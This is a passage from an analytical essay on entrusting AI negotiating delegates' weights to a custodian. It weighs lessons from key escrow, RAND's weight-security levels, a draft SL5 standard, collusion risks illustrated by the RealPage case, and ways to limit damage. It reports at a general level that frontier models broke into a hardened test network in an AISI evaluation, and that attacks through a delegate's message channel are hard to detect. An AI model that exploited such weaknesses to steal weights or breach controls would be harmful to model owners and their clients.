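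Second, a custodian concentrates risk, because one break-in can harm everyone who relies on it. Many American agencies lost sensitive data when hackers broke into the Office of Personnel Management, because they all relied on that one institution, which had poor security. In 2011 thieves stole secret codes from RSA, whose devices protected other organisations' logins, and this weakened its customers' security too.

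The third is complexity, since each added feature can interact with the others to create a flaw. The National Security Agency (NSA), perhaps the world's most skilled cryptographic organisation, designed the Clipper system, yet researchers found several flaws in it. In Greece, unknown people tapped the phones of about 100 senior officials, including the prime minister, for ten months in 2004 and 2005. They used an interface built into a telephone switch for lawful wiretaps. When the NSA tested switches with such interfaces, it found security problems in every one.

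This objection also applies to many of the safeguards that custody needs. An update channel, access for auditors and a standby copy in another country each protect one of the parties, but each also gives a thief another way to reach the weights. A custodian should leave out any feature that the deal doesn't need.

Other objections depended on what the police wanted. They wanted to read messages without telling the key's owner. Abelson and colleagues wrote in 1997 that this removed the owner's vigilance, the first line of defence against misuse. With a custodian, the seller can receive a record of every access and raise the alarm. The police also wanted an answer within two hours, at any hour, from a system that might have to serve more than 17,000 law enforcement agencies in the United States alone. A custodian answers to two parties who agreed on the procedure beforehand, and can usually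 take a day to check a request.

The seller also deposits its delegate voluntarily. Key escrow would have burdened millions of people who got nothing in return, whereas a seller can weigh the risk of theft against the sales that custody makes possible. But it may have little choice if most buyers refuse to deal without a custodian. And after the deposit, it can't withdraw the files at will, so it loses some of the control that owners need, according to the 1997 report.

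How much the debate applies also depends on the form of custody:

| Objection to key escrow | Stored reference copy | Hosted delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders may abuse their access | Applies | Applies, usually to more staff |
| One break-in exposes many clients | Applies | Applies |
| Extra features create flaws | Applies a little | Applies strongly |
| The keys must always be available | Doesn't apply | Applies |
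| The owner doesn't know about access | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |

The risk of theft depends most on how readily available the weights must be. Abelson and colleagues noted in 2015 that engineers normally protect very valuable keys by keeping them offline or splitting them among several holders, but that neither would be practical for keys the police need quickly. A custodian that only stores an agent can do both. One that runs the agent all day has to keep the decrypted weights in its machines' memory, where a thief would look for them.

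### How strong the defences should be

RAND's report introduced the security levels that AI companies and researchers now use to discuss the theft of weights. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, RAND identifies 38 distinct methods of attack and defines five levels. Security Level 1 (SL1) should stop amateurs, SL3 should stop criminal gangs or insiders, and SL5 is for an owner that a powerful state has made a priority target.

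These levels are a guide to how well a custodian can keep weights secret. They are a weaker guide to whether it can keep them unchanged, because RAND left model integrity outside the report's scope. Even if a custodian has reached SL3, a buyer should still ask who can load a new file.

No one has yet finished a standard for the top level, SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary draft, published in March 2026 and meant to enable leading AI companies to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It is designed for an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Unlike RAND's work, it is meant to protect the integrity and availability of models as well as their secrecy.

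Their draft puts the weights in isolated "weight enclaves" that run only approved, signed code. A physical limit on outgoing data would keep the weights inside even if other defences failed. Two people would have to authorise critical operations, and only people with the highest clearance could enter the most sensitive areas alone. A custodian would want nearly all of this, and the limit on outgoing data would suit a negotiating delegate because its messages are short.

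But the draft also cuts the whole network off from the outside world. That works for a company using a model for its own research, and for a custodian storing a reference copy, but a hosted delegate has to exchange messages with the buyer. Two rival states that wanted SL5 protection for a working delegate would need at least one narrow channel that the draft doesn't allow. Any message through it could be an attack, and Thiergart and colleagues say reliably detecting such attacks is an unsolved research problem.

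Attackers are also improving. Two frontier models broke into a hardened test network unaided in every completed run, according to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), and Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models' safeguards were off, nobody was responding to the attack, and a setup error worked in their favour. RAND's levels match defences to an attacker's resources, so if AI makes skill easier to acquire, a custodian may need a higher level to stop the same gang.

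### Avoiding a second copy

A seller might reply that it does not need to hand over its files. It could publish their fingerprint and let an auditor periodically confirm, through a proof of retention, that it still has them. The auditor would never hold a copy, so this arrangement adds almost no risk of theft.

Avoiding the added risk of theft from a custodian is a serious advantage for the owner of a valuable model. RAND cites a reported cost of $78 million to train GPT-4, a leading model of 2023. If a theft would lose its owner roughly that much, an extra 1 per cent yearly chance of theft means an expected loss of $780,000 a year. Few sales would justify that, but a small firm using an openly published model would risk almost nothing by making a deposit.

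The seller's alternative gives up control over the delegate that negotiates. A proof of retention doesn't show that the stored files work or that the seller is negotiating with them. Without a copy, an auditor also can't replay a disputed deal on its own. The seller could avoid creating an outside copy by letting the auditor run tests and replays on the seller's premises, but it would still have to let the auditor in after a dispute, when it might prefer to refuse.

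The arrangement therefore suits a seller with an expensive model, a reputation to protect and money held as security. A buyer who needs to prevent retuning, not just punish it, has to accept hosting and its risk of theft. The seller can reduce that risk by using a cheaper model for the delegate and keeping its best model in-house.

### One custodian for several rivals

Rival sellers may well choose the same custodian, because buyers already trust it. Even if the custodian never profits from their secrets, information that passes between sellers can keep prices high.

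A custodian that let rival sellers see changes in each other's minimum prices could keep prices high by making secret price cuts impossible. Suppose two sellers each have a cost of 30 per sale and face ten buyers in turn, each willing to pay up to 80. If both sellers ask for 79 and share the buyers equally, each earns 245. One could secretly drop its price to 78 and win every sale, earning 48 each time, until the other noticed and a price war brought the price down to 30, ending both sellers' profits. The secret cut earns more than sharing the buyers if it lasts for six sales, which earn 288, but not if the rival notices after five, which earn 240. If the custodian revealed every cut immediately, neither seller would gain from undercutting the other, and buyers would go on paying 79.

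RealPage, a Texas company that sells software that recommends rents to landlords, has faced a similar accusation in American courts. In August 2024 the Justice Department and eight states sued it, alleging that competing landlords gave RealPage private data on their rents and leases, and that the software used this data to recommend rents to all of them. If so, the landlords could align their prices without speaking to one another. RealPage denied wrongdoing and said that landlords were free to reject its recommendations.

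RealPage agreed to a proposed settlement with the Justice Department in November 2025, without admitting liability. Its software would stop using competitors' private data to set rents, and RealPage could train its models on private data only if the data was at least 12 months old. RealPage would also remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned competitors' prices, and accept a court-appointed monitor. In a separate case brought by tenants, more than two dozen landlords agreed to pay over $141 million in total.

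RealPage combined its customers' data as part of its product. A custodian doesn't need to combine its clients' data, so it is easier to defend. But it could end up in the same position if it gave all its clients one feed of market prices that included their private offers, or used lessons from everyone's negotiations to improve every client's delegate. The harm could also be greater, because a landlord can ignore a recommended rent, while a hosted delegate acts on whatever data it receives.

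State laws passed in 2025 make such mistakes more dangerous. A California law in force since January 2026 covers any pricing method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence a price. It forbids using or distributing one as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or pressuring anyone to adopt the price it recommends. New York's law covers only housing but is stricter, since it can apply even when the software uses public data. Connecticut has also restricted software that sets rents.

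A custodian that kept each seller's data apart would probably not be offering a shared pricing method as California defines it. A custodian that supplied the delegates as well as guarding them would be much closer to doing so. Even if the data were kept apart, two delegates built on the same model with similar instructions might arrive at similar prices without exchanging information.

### Reducing the damage

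The custodian should give each client its own encryption key. Abelson and colleagues warned in 1997 that using a single key for everyone creates a single point of failure, but that managing many keys brings its own complications. The custodian could also divide its staff and machines. If it split the 50 delegates from the earlier example into ten groups, each with its own team, a break-in would yield 500 instead of 5,000, which is less than the 1,000 it costs. The custodian should put rivals in different groups.

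The seller can limit what a theft or leak would expose by depositing less. A delegate that sells one product doesn't need the seller's full price list, its customer records or notes from unrelated negotiations.

A sealed running environment, such as the secure enclave in Google's trial, keeps the custodian's administrators from reading the delegate's memory. But Thiergart and colleagues note that makers of today's commercial AI chips don't claim to protect the chips against physical attacks. The custodian's technicians have physical access to the machines, so the two-person rule is still necessary.

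The custodian should encrypt the records of each deal with a new key and destroy that key when the time for disputes has passed, so that a thief can't read old records. If buyers have 90 days to complain, a thief could then read only the minimum prices from the last 90 days of deals. The seller can't verify that the custodian kept no copies, so the agreement should also make the custodian pay if a deleted record turns up later.

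Insurance covers the losses that remain, while the bond described earlier is mainly meant to discourage the custodian from cheating. An insurer that has to pay for break-ins also has a reason to inspect the custodian's defences. But one break-in can hurt every client at once. If the 50 clients each lose 200, a policy with a limit of 2,000 would pay each of them only 40. The policy should pay a fixed sum once an investigator confirms that a thief reached a client's files, because a seller could rarely prove which of its later bargains went badly because of the theft.
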